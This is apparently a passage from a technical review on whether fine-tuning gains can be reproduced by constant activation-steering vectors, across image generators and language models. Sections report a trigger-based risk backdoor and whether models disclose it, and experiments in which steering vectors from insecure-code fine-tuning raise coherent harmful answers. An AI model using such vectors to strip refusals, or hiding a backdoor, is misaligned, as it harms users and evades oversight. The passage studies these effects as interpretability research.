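Both models stay frozen during fitting, which does not use the reward. Once fitted, the vectors work without the fine-tuned model, so they meet the definition of a portable representation, at least for new prompts of the same kind.

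The table compares these fitted vectors with mean-difference vectors. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are models that predict human preferences. The text-rendering reward measures whether the requested words appear in the image, and GenEval checks the objects and their number, colours and positions.

| Base model | Reward | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
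| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, without a penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Visual puzzles scored by a rule | 60.8% | 89.8% |

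The fitted vectors recover 90.0–96.3% of the gain on the six image models. The video results are less certain, since the interval for the puzzles runs from 76% to 106%. Meral and colleagues also tried four other fine-tuned video models, but left them out because none had a clear gain to explain.

The researchers also compared individual images. On GenEval, the base model failed and the fine-tuned model succeeded on 641 combinations of prompt and starting noise. The steered model succeeded on 91.4% of these. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 93.3% when it tried the same prompts with different noise, so the agreement is about as close as one could expect.

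The vectors also reproduced side effects of training on PickScore, which made images less colourful and less varied. The fine-tuned model kept 55.0% of the base model's colour variation, and the steered model kept 54.2%. They kept 51.7% and 52.2%, respectively, of the base model's variety among images from the same prompt.

### Why averaging recovers so little

On text rendering, the mean-difference vectors recover 21.5% of the gain and Meral and colleagues' vectors recover 94.4%, though both sets come from the same pair of models. The mean-difference vector is the constant closest to the activation shifts, whereas Meral and colleagues fit their vectors to the model's output. A large activation shift in one direction may have less effect later in the network than a small shift in another.

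For PickScore, the main problem with the mean-difference vectors was that they were too short. When the researchers stretched them to the length of the fitted vectors, the share of the gain they recovered rose from 61% to 79%. For text rendering, stretching raised it from 21.5% to 58%. The researchers also split the fitted vectors into one part along the mean-difference vectors and one part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part alone kept 96% of the fitted vectors' text-rendering gain.

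The fitted vectors raised PickScore by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7, so length alone doesn't explain the gain either.

### A LoRA of the same size

Meral and colleagues tested whether a change that varies with the input would recover more of the gains. They fitted a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, on the same images and for the same number of updates. The LoRA recovered 97.0% of the text-rendering gain and 90.8% of the PickScore gain, which is not detectably different from the vectors' 94.4% and 90.8%. On Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered 69.7% and the vectors recovered 111.9%.

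So at this size, being able to vary with the input gave no visible advantage, though it may in a larger LoRA. In another test, a rank-32 LoRA fitted in the same way gained 1.57 PickScore points, compared with 1.47 for the vectors and 1.61 for the fine-tuned model.

The success of 188 vectors also doesn't mean that the weight change itself is simple. Keeping only the first rank of each matrix in the original LoRAs recovered 43.1% of the PickScore gain and 62.8% of the text-rendering gain, less than the constant vectors fitted from scratch.

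### Subjects that the base model cannot draw

The vectors worked less well on models that had learned a new subject by supervised training. DreamBooth, the method used for these models, trains an image generator on a few pictures of one subject so that it can draw that subject in other scenes. Meral and colleagues invented six people, made ten images of each and trained a LoRA on each person. They measured how closely the faces in new images resembled those in the training images.

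Fitted vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in resemblance, and LoRAs of the same size recovered 81–91%. On four other subjects, the vectors recovered 73–95% and the LoRAs 94–100%. The steered models drew roughly the right subject but missed details, such as the painted face of a toy cat and the thorns of a cactus character.

Fixed vectors therefore work less well here than after reinforcement learning, but they still recover most of the gain, even for people who didn't exist when the base model was trained. Recovering a large share of the gain doesn't by itself prove that the base model already had the ability.

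### Training the image vectors on the reward

The fitted vectors miss between 4% and 10% of the gain on the image models. Either fixed vectors can't reproduce the rest, or the fitting doesn't find the ones that can. To find out which, Meral and colleagues trained only the vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, starting from zero, with the reinforcement-learning method that had produced the fine-tuned models.

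These vectors reached 104.6% of the text-rendering gain and 103.6% of the PickScore gain, so fixed vectors can reproduce the whole gain in both cases. In a study, 25 raters preferred the steered images to the base model's 62–65% of the time. They preferred them to the fine-tuned model's images 52% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance.

### How one constant changes each image differently

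The frozen network has to supply the words that a particular sign should show, and attention is one place where it can do so. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each image token draws on both text tokens and other image tokens. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text. Adding the same vector k to every text token's key changes this share to m′, where

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(qᵀk/√d)

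Here q is the image token's query and d is its dimension. Since q differs between image tokens, the same k can raise one token's attention to the text and lower another's. Suppose two image tokens each give 20% of their attention to the text, and qᵀk/√d is 1.39 for the first and −1.39 for the second. The first token's share rises to 50% and the second's falls to 6%.

If the text values also shift by a constant u, attention's output for that image token changes by

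(m′ − m)(a_text − a_image) + m′u

where a_text and a_image are the averages, weighted by attention, of what the token reads from the text and from the image. The first term contains a_text, which depends on the prompt. So a constant can make an image token take in more of the requested words without containing those words.

This calculation is exact only if every text key shifts by the same amount. In the real model, a normalisation step makes the shifts differ between tokens, so the constant's effects can vary in additional ways.

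The formula also predicts a case where a constant should fail. Wan2.1 has a separate attention step that attends only to text. Adding the same shift to every key in this step multiplies all the attention weights by the same factor, which cancels out when the weights are normalized. When the researchers added a constant only to the input used to compute the keys, it recovered −8% of the gain, with an interval that includes zero. When they added a constant to all of this step's text inputs, it recovered 108%.

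### Blocking one path

To test whether the fine-tuned models rely on the same path, Meral and colleagues ran them normally, except that image tokens attended to the base model's text keys and values. They did the same with the steered models. The table shows how much of each model's own gain remained.

| Model | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with fitted vectors | 20.5% | 10.5% |
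| Fine-tuned model | 26.4% | 24.5% |

Most of the gain disappeared in all four cases. Blocking what text tokens read from image tokens left at least 84.4% of the gain, so mixing activations from two models doesn't by itself explain the loss. Both the vectors and the weight changes seem to improve the image mainly through what image tokens read from the text.

Many different changes could act through this path, but a further test was more specific. The researchers again replaced the text keys and values in the model fine-tuned for text rendering, this time with those from the base model with the text-rendering vectors added. The fine-tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with only 44.0% when the PickScore vectors were used instead. The effect of the text-rendering vectors on this path is therefore a good substitute for the effect of the weight change.

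When applied only to text tokens, in the early steps and in the run with the prompt, 23 vectors recovered 89.5% of the text-rendering gain and 73.7% of the PickScore gain.

### Does reinforcement learning only elicit existing abilities?

Sinii, Venhoff, Meral and their colleagues all take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly elicits what the base model can already do. This claim could mean that the original weights still perform all the computation that depends on the question. A fixed vector that reproduces the gains shows that they can, because the vector is the same for every question. The claim could also mean that the base model would already succeed with a better prompt or enough attempts, which is harder to show.

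In the bias-only study, Sinii and colleagues rely on a working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A large enough vector can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may then compute something they have never computed before. The vectors also contain 100,000 numbers or more in many of these models, which training could use to store new information. The invented faces suggest that some of this happens.

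There is better evidence that the base models already had some of the abilities. Adding "To" gives Qwen part of its gain without changing the model. The reward that Vakada and colleagues used contains no information about which answers are correct beyond what the model's own answers provide. Still, their vectors did more than make the model give its most common answer. Majority voting with the untrained models scored 73.4% and 65.5% on MATH-500, below the 76.7% and 79.5% that the vectors reached with a single answer.

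The image generators also succeeded occasionally before fine-tuning. Meral and colleagues selected GenEval prompts that the base model had failed with three different starting noises. With a fourth, it got 14.9% of them right. On these hard prompts, the vectors recovered 97.7% of the fine-tuned model's gain. This fits the idea that training makes rare successes common, but it doesn't show that the base model could succeed on every prompt.

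The contrast with supervised training may come from how unfamiliar the training material was rather than from the training method. The supervised models in these studies learned from material that the base model couldn't have produced, either a new person's face or a stronger model's reasoning, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own attempts. Supervised training on the base model's own best answers could test this explanation. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors may do poorly on distilled models because of limitations in their optimisation method.

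Even for reinforcement learning, the recovery is sometimes incomplete. On the harder tests, the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues recover only about half of the gain for their 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Meral and colleagues leave open whether earning these rewards requires no new input-dependent computation or whether current training methods fail to learn it.

### Producing a gain and explaining the weight change

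The vectors trained on a reward, including the image vectors that exceeded 100%, show only that a fixed vector can produce the gain, because their training never used the fine-tuned weights.

The vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted to existing models also provide evidence about the weight changes. They produce the same side effects as the weight changes and mostly the same successes. Their effect on the text keys and values can replace the weight change's effect. For PickScore, they also point in nearly the same direction as the average activation shift, so it is reasonable to say that the fine-tuned model works partly by adding something like these vectors.

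For text rendering, however, nearly all of the fitted vectors' gain comes from the part perpendicular to the average shift. The fine-tuned model does not, on average, move its activations in that direction, so it can't be getting its gain simply by adding these vectors. Two fits from different starting points also gained almost the same amount, 0.317 and 0.324, but their vectors had a cosine of only 0.33, so at most one of them could be the vector through which the weight change works.

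The vectors also don't reproduce everything the weight change does. On new noisy images, they closed 68.9% of the squared difference in velocity between the base model and the text-rendering model, although they recovered 94.4% of the gain in reward. The weight change and the vectors may have similar effects by the time the image tokens attend to the text, but they act through different activations. For text rendering, the title therefore overstates the result by saying that this training "is" activation steering. Meral and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the fine-tuned models need these vectors.

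## Constant and input-dependent directions in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example answers written by people or other models. Sometimes this shifts the model's activations in the same direction on every input, and adding a fixed vector can replace it. In other cases, the shift should occur only on certain inputs, so a fixed vector works only if a rule determines when to add it or if the rest of the network makes its effect depend on the input.

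### Concepts learned from scattered examples

The clearest case for a constant direction comes from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information spread across its fine-tuning examples to answer questions unlike those examples. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four such tasks on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*.

| Task | Fine-tuning examples | Later test |
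|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices between a risky and a safe option, without labels, in which the model always picks the same kind | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when the prompt contains a trigger, safe choices otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
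| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? |

The researchers trained rank-64 LoRAs either on the MLPs in every layer or on one MLP matrix in a single layer. For risky or safe behaviour, a LoRA at layer 22 did as well as one covering all layers. For locations and functions, single-layer LoRAs often passed the later test and all-layer LoRAs almost never did, probably because the single-layer LoRAs overfit less.

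A rank-64 LoRA can push activations in up to 64 independent directions. To see how many it uses, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that the single-layer LoRAs added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of vectors. For three of the tasks, its absolute value was nearly always close to 1, so the LoRA pushes activations along almost the same line in a text about gambles as in one about naval history.

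This doesn't yet show that the push is constant. The absolute value of the cosine counts opposite vectors as parallel and ignores length, so a LoRA that pushed hard on one text and barely on the other would give the same result. Gröger and colleagues also found that even LoRAs with random weights produce fairly parallel shifts.

Steering is a better test. The researchers extracted a vector from each LoRA by averaging the directions of its additions or taking their first principal component, and set its length to the additions' average component along that direction. On the function 3x + 2, these vectors matched the LoRA at some early layers, but their results varied more and were worse overall. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the LoRAs on all three tasks.

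For risky or safe behaviour, the researchers added the trained vector at the last token before the answer. For locations and functions, they added it only at the codename, so the input does determine whether the vector is added. Finding the codename only requires matching a string of characters, which is simple enough for the vector to count as portable. But a model that learned ten codenames would need ten vectors and a way to choose between them.

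Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept, such as risk, and uses that representation both when it acts and when it describes itself. The vector extracted from the model trained to be safe fits this account, since it aligns with the output tokens for "cautious", "lowering" and similar words in several languages. The vectors for locations and functions did not align with any recognisable words, and they had little in common with the obvious candidate, the average activation on the real name minus that on the codename. Retraining a vector from another random seed gave a quite different one. As with the image generators, a vector that works need not be the one the fine-tuned model uses.

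*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models that learned to write insecure code or to play a game in which they must get the user to say a secret word. The table shows how often the models correctly described their trained behaviour.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
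|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-1 LoRA on one matrix always writes along a single direction, so the extracted vector mainly tests whether the amount written along that direction can also be constant. Fixing the amount lowered scores by at most nine points. Bozoukov and colleagues don't give base-model scores, so we can't work out what share of the fine-tuning improvement the vector recovers.

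The vectors didn't carry over between tasks. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model separately on risky choices and insecure code, vectors from risky choices produced correct self-descriptions about code only 18–22% of the time, and vectors from code produced correct self-descriptions about risk even less often. There seems to be no general "self-awareness" vector here, which fits the idea that each vector promotes a concept that then appears in the model's answers about itself.

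### A constant that acts only when a trigger is present

A model with the risk backdoor should take risks only when it sees the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector for this task and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The steered model was right almost 100% of the time on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to need a vector that depends on the input.

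They tentatively suggest that the constant redirects attention, much as in the image generators. Suppose the trigger's tokens already carry a value that favours risky answers, but the last token gives them only 1% of its attention. A constant added at the last token changes its query and could raise this share to 50%. Without the trigger, no tokens match the new query, so the same constant has little effect. To test this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the base model's. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

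The model never learned to report its backdoor. Both the vectors and the LoRAs scored below the original model on that test, so the failure doesn't show that the task needs an input-dependent weight change. The comparison of LoRA vectors also leaves this task out. We therefore know that a constant vector can produce the conditional choices, but not whether the LoRA produces them that way.

### One direction per matrix for reasoning

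Reasoning is harder to reduce to a constant, because a long solution involves many different steps. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a thinking model. They compared full fine-tuning with training a rank-1 LoRA on each of the seven main matrices in every layer. Together, the LoRAs have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

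| Test | Base | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME result is the least certain, because each of the test's 30 problems changes the share by nine points.

The rank-1 adapter has 448 separate parts rather than a single steering vector. Like any rank-one change, each part adds a fixed direction to its output, scaled by an amount it computes from its input, so the adapter computes 448 new numbers at every token. Only 128 of the parts write directly to the residual stream. The others change the attention queries, keys and values or the activations inside the MLPs, where even a constant change can affect each input differently.

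Ward and colleagues looked for the text on which each number was largest. One part responds mainly to the word "Wait", which often comes just before the model rechecks its work. Others respond to single-letter variables and exponents, or to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names. Compared with ordinary MLP neurons, the parts respond more often to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and words that organise an argument.

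A fixed vector would represent such a signal badly. Suppose a part's amount is 10 at one token in a hundred and 0 at the rest. Its average is 0.1, and this constant accounts for only 1% of the average squared push. Adding 0.1 at every token would be almost useless if the model needs the full push at that one token.

However, knowing what a part responds to doesn't tell us what it does. A language model wrote the descriptions and rated only 22% of the parts as responding to one clear thing. Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model with the learned directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only when they used more than 50 times the normal amount, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly.

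Removing parts of the adapter gives some evidence about what they do. The model did worse without the attention parts but still better than the base model. Its performance collapsed without the MLP parts, and on one test it fell below the base model's. The parts on the MLPs' gate matrices had the largest average effect on the model's predictions.

None of these experiments shows that the amounts have to vary. One could test this by replacing each of the 448 amounts with its average and measuring the scores again. The answer isn't obvious, because Gröger and colleagues kept most of the gain when they did something similar with other LoRAs, but Venhoff and colleagues' vectors recovered little of the gain in distilled models.

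### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a constant, that constant should appear even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on false facts, bad advice, a hidden word in a guessing game, or number sequences that made the model prefer cats. Other researchers had trained some of these models for experiments.

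Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the activation shifts at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average shift, they inserted it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words and checked which tokens the model predicted next. The shift from a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced tokens including "Culinary" and "masterful". At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the models.

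The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

When Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model with the average shift, it also produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in topic and style, including jokes that turned into investment advice. This model already had the shift, and they used the largest strength that kept the text coherent. Steering this way exaggerates a tendency so that an analyst can see it, but it doesn't show whether the same vector would give the base model the trained behaviour.

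In another experiment, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average shift with the base model's component. Three models trained on false facts then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the constant shift had improved predictions on the training topic and worsened them elsewhere. They therefore regard the shift as a form of overfitting. The small Gemma model became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on it.

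### Misalignment vectors from pairs of models

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether average activation shifts can produce this effect. The researchers fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then measured the average shift by running each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same coding requests without the answers. They added three times this shift to the base model at two to four middle layers, during the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer. The results below show the percentage of answers to 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark that were both coherent and harmful.

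| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base with vectors | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% | 125% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 26.3% | 39.7% | 151% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% | 204% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% | 317% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 809% |

Here the "gain" is an increase in harmful answers. The vectors cause a larger increase than fine-tuning in every model, and the difference in the last three is so large that the vectors are very unlikely to be reproducing what fine-tuning does. On a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers from Gemma and Llama, but the vectors increased them.

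Fine-tuned models often inserted code that nobody had asked for, while steered models did so much less. The steered models also answered some requests that the fine-tuned models refused.

The strength of the vectors explains part of the difference. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers added the average shift at layers 0 to 15 and varied its strength.

| Strength | Coherent harmful answers (StrongREJECT) |
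|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% |

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time. At strength 1, the actual size of the average shift, the vectors produced one harmful answer in 313. At strength 5, nearly all the output was incoherent, so the low rate of harmful answers doesn't mean the model had become safe.

Even a strength of 1 probably adds more than fine-tuning does, because the shift measured at each layer already includes the effect of earlier layers, and adding it at 16 successive layers counts much of it repeatedly. The average shift on coding prompts therefore doesn't seem to explain why the fine-tuned model answers harmful requests, though a shift that appears on those requests or during the answer might.

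Steering experiments often use unnaturally large vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that vectors strong enough to make models perform simple word tasks were much larger than the models' natural activation changes. The vectors' direction still mattered in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect. But when the researchers swapped the answer labels, the unedited models followed the new labels and the steering effect did not. A large vector can therefore produce the right answers without recreating the model's own computation.

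The misalignment researchers also built vectors from a model trained on secure code. These vectors produced no harmful answers, even at triple strength, so size alone doesn't explain the effect of the insecure-code vectors. But the secure-code model itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 0% for the base model. The average shift therefore recovered none of this change in behaviour.

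The insecure-code shift isn't concentrated in its main direction either. When the researchers projected the vectors onto a single dimension and restored their length, the harmful answers disappeared. With ten dimensions, the rate of harmful answers was 13.4%, below the 23.3% for the full vectors in the main test. Another run with apparently identical settings gave 33.6%, so differences of ten points between these results may not be meaningful.

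Finally, both benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, so a vector that only weakens refusal would do well on them. The original studies of emergent misalignment also asked harmless open-ended questions. The results show that a narrow training set can yield a vector with broad effects on refusal, but they are weaker evidence about whether the vector produces the wider change in the model's character.

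### Why narrow data favour a constant

The training data in most of these experiments share some feature, such as a topic, a style or a preference, so the same shift helps on nearly every example. Suppose that fine-tuning documents need a shift of 1 along some direction and ordinary text needs a shift of 0. If training includes only the documents, a constant shift of 1 fits perfectly, and the model doesn't need to learn when to leave it out. If the documents make up a fraction p of the training text and ordinary text makes up the rest, the best constant is p, which leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p) that only an input-dependent shift can remove. With equal amounts of both, the best constant is 0.5 and the error is 0.25.

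Minder and colleagues tested mixing by adding web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One part web text to ten parts documents already weakened the traces considerably. At this ratio, the best constant in the example above would fall only to 0.91, so the weakening suggests that the models had begun to make the shift depend on the topic. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing also made the small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma. Those two models could therefore learn most of the material without such a strong constant.

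Mixing ordinary conversations into training data of bad medical, financial and sports advice similarly weakened the traces, but the models remained misaligned. The readability of the constant direction is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" that starts as the same model learns to prefer cats by training on those numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a fixed vector reproduces much of the instruction's effect on the teacher, so the training data come from something close to a constant shift. They also found that the student's average shift from the original model points in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model produced the preference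 without fine-tuning. Replacing the student's component along the direction of that shift with the original model's removed more than half of the preference.

Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the preferences that a steering vector could produce. For the four animals where steering had no effect, the students learned no preference. Random vectors also produced a matching shift in students trained on the steered model's output, but didn't meaningfully change their preferences. Supervised training can evidently recover a constant vector when that vector helped generate the examples.

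Subliminal learning seems to depend on small adapters. Blank and colleagues observed it only with low-rank training, and the student models learned steering vectors less consistently under full fine-tuning. But the traces that Minder and colleagues found were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. When the data has an obvious shared topic, its narrowness appears to matter more than adapter size.

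Narrow data don't guarantee that a constant is enough, as the details missing from the single-subject images of Meral and colleagues showed.

Broad post-training, which turns a base model into a general assistant, has to produce different changes on different prompts. The model should refuse one request, write code for another and keep a third answer short. A constant direction can produce what these changes share, such as a conversational format, but it can't produce the differences unless the base model already represents how to respond to each prompt.

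Direct evidence on this point is limited. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosines above 0.96 between the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after training on each of four ordinary tasks. Even at a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length. The cosines also don't show whether the difference is the same for every input.

Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. They didn't have the original training data and used a public chat dataset instead, so they could have missed a signal specific to those models. They also examined models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, whose training examples are more varied than those of the narrow models. The traces in these models were much weaker, though the agent could still sometimes recognise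 the subject from them.

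## Reading, transplanting and adding weight changes

Vectors and copied activations can show which activations a gain passes through, but not which weight changes produced it. Some researchers therefore work with the weight change itself. They copy parts of it into the base model, or add or subtract all of it, and a few have tried to read from it what a model has learned.

### Two kinds of patch in the same models

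Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weights and activations by running weight patching and cross-model activation patching on the same pairs of models. Each pair is a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version. Most results are for Llama-3.2-3B, and the researchers repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The prompts come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters or without commas.

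The researchers tested attention heads and MLP neurons one at a time. In a linear layer, copying the tuned weights into the base model changes the output only by ΔWz, because the layer still receives the base model's input z. Copying the tuned activation also adds Wδ and ΔWδ, which depend on the input shift δ from earlier layers.

In a gated MLP, a neuron is one entry of the hidden vector. Sun and colleagues copy all of its weights, which are the rows of W_g and W_u that compute the entry and the column of W_d that writes the result to the residual stream. For an attention head, they copy the query and output weights but not the key and value weights. Several heads share keys and values in some models, so copying those weights would alter other heads too. The test therefore leaves out anything that instruction tuning stored in the key and value weights.

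### An activation vector as the yardstick

Whether a model follows an instruction often becomes clear only over a whole answer, which makes the text itself an awkward measure for testing so many components. Sun and colleagues use an internal measure instead. They run the tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it, then average the difference in activations at one chosen token:

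v = average of [h_tuned(with instruction) − h_tuned(without instruction)]

They compute this instruction direction at several layers, steer the base model with each version, and keep the layer where steering restores the most accuracy. In every task they used, that layer was in the middle or later part of the network.

A model's score F on a prompt is the similarity between v and the model's activation at that layer and token. The restoration score of a component is then

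restoration = average of (F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron's weights, that neuron restores 25% of the difference. The formula has the same form as the recovered share, but it measures movement toward the instruction direction, which need not mean better answers. It can also be unstable because it divides for each prompt before averaging. On a prompt where the two models differ by only 0.01, a change of 0.02 counts as 200%.

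The steering step is itself a test of a portable representation. The researchers do not add the same amount of v every time. If v̂ is v rescaled to length one and μ̄ is the average component along v̂ in the tuned model on prompts with the instruction, they add

(μ̄ − v̂ᵀh)v̂

to the base activation h. With μ̄ = 10, an activation whose component is 7 gets 3 more, and one whose component is 2 gets 8 more. The rule needs only a stored direction, a stored number and the base model's own activation, so it meets the definition of portability.

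Using a single direction as the yardstick also limits the comparison to behaviours that such a direction can already restore to some extent. Only six IFEval tasks gave a direction reliable enough to use: writing in capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, putting it in quotation marks, and highlighting a set number of passages. The directions for the other tasks were too weak. Weight patching might show a different pattern for gains that no single direction can restore.

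### Screening neurons with a gradient

Exact weight patching needs a separate patched model for each component. For the neurons of Llama-2-13B, this took 1.77 million seconds, or about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimate the scores from a gradient, which gives the rate at which F changes as each weight changes. For a component c, the estimate is

average of [Σ Δθ_p × ∂F/∂θ_p] / (F_tuned − F_base)

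where the sum runs over all the weights p in the component. Each term multiplies the distance that training moved a weight by the effect of a small movement of that weight in the base model. A gradient calculation covers all the components together, and the same job on Llama-2-13B took 28 seconds.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it ignores how changes combine, and it finds only some of the right components. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked components that the exact and estimated rankings share, averaged over the six tasks.

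| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% |

The researchers use the estimate to select candidates and then test the best ones exactly. This catches false positives but misses important neurons that the estimate ranks too low.

### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

For the instruction to write in capitals in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching tends to rank middle-layer attention heads and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching tends to rank early-layer neurons highest. The two rankings have little in common. Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning stores the new behaviour mainly in early-layer neurons, that middle-layer heads collect and pass on the resulting signal, and that later neurons turn it into text.

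To test this account, they knocked out the top-ranked components and, in separate runs, restored them in the base model.

| Components | Effect of knocking them out | Effect of restoring them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the yardstick layer, ranked by activation patching | Sharp drop in performance | Limited recovery |
| Neurons before the yardstick layer, ranked by weight patching | Larger drop | Much larger recovery |
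| Heads after the yardstick layer | A drop for some of them | Weak recovery |
| Neurons after the yardstick layer | Rapid collapse | Large recovery |

These results fit the account, but the restoration test favours the neurons because it copies only weights. If training barely changed the weights of a head that relays a signal from earlier layers, copying them will recover little, even if much of the gain passes through that head. The limited recovery therefore suggests that training stored little of the gain in these heads' weights. Their activations could still be sufficient. In the box-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, copying the outputs of one group of heads was enough to reproduce that study's whole gain.

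Sun and colleagues also looked for a link between the two rankings. For each of the 20 heads that scored highest in activation patching, they identified the earlier neurons whose weight changes push the head's input in a direction that raises F. They then counted how many of those neurons they had also found with weight patching.

| Model | Best head | Average of the top 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
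|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

These figures are averages over the six tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best head's overlap was 77.5% for writing in capitals but only 40.5% for dividing the answer into sections.

The overlap is high for neurons drawn from such a large pool, so the early neurons probably supply the heads. But some of the agreement comes from how the scores are defined, since the tracing score and the estimated weight-patching score both multiply weight changes by gradients of F. If everything that affected F passed through one head, the two scores would rank the earlier neurons identically.

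Better evidence comes from restoring part of the weight change and testing the model's answers. Copying the weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following gain. Components selected by weight patching consistently did better than those selected by activation patching. Like weight patching, this test copies weights, but it measures behaviour instead of similarity to v.

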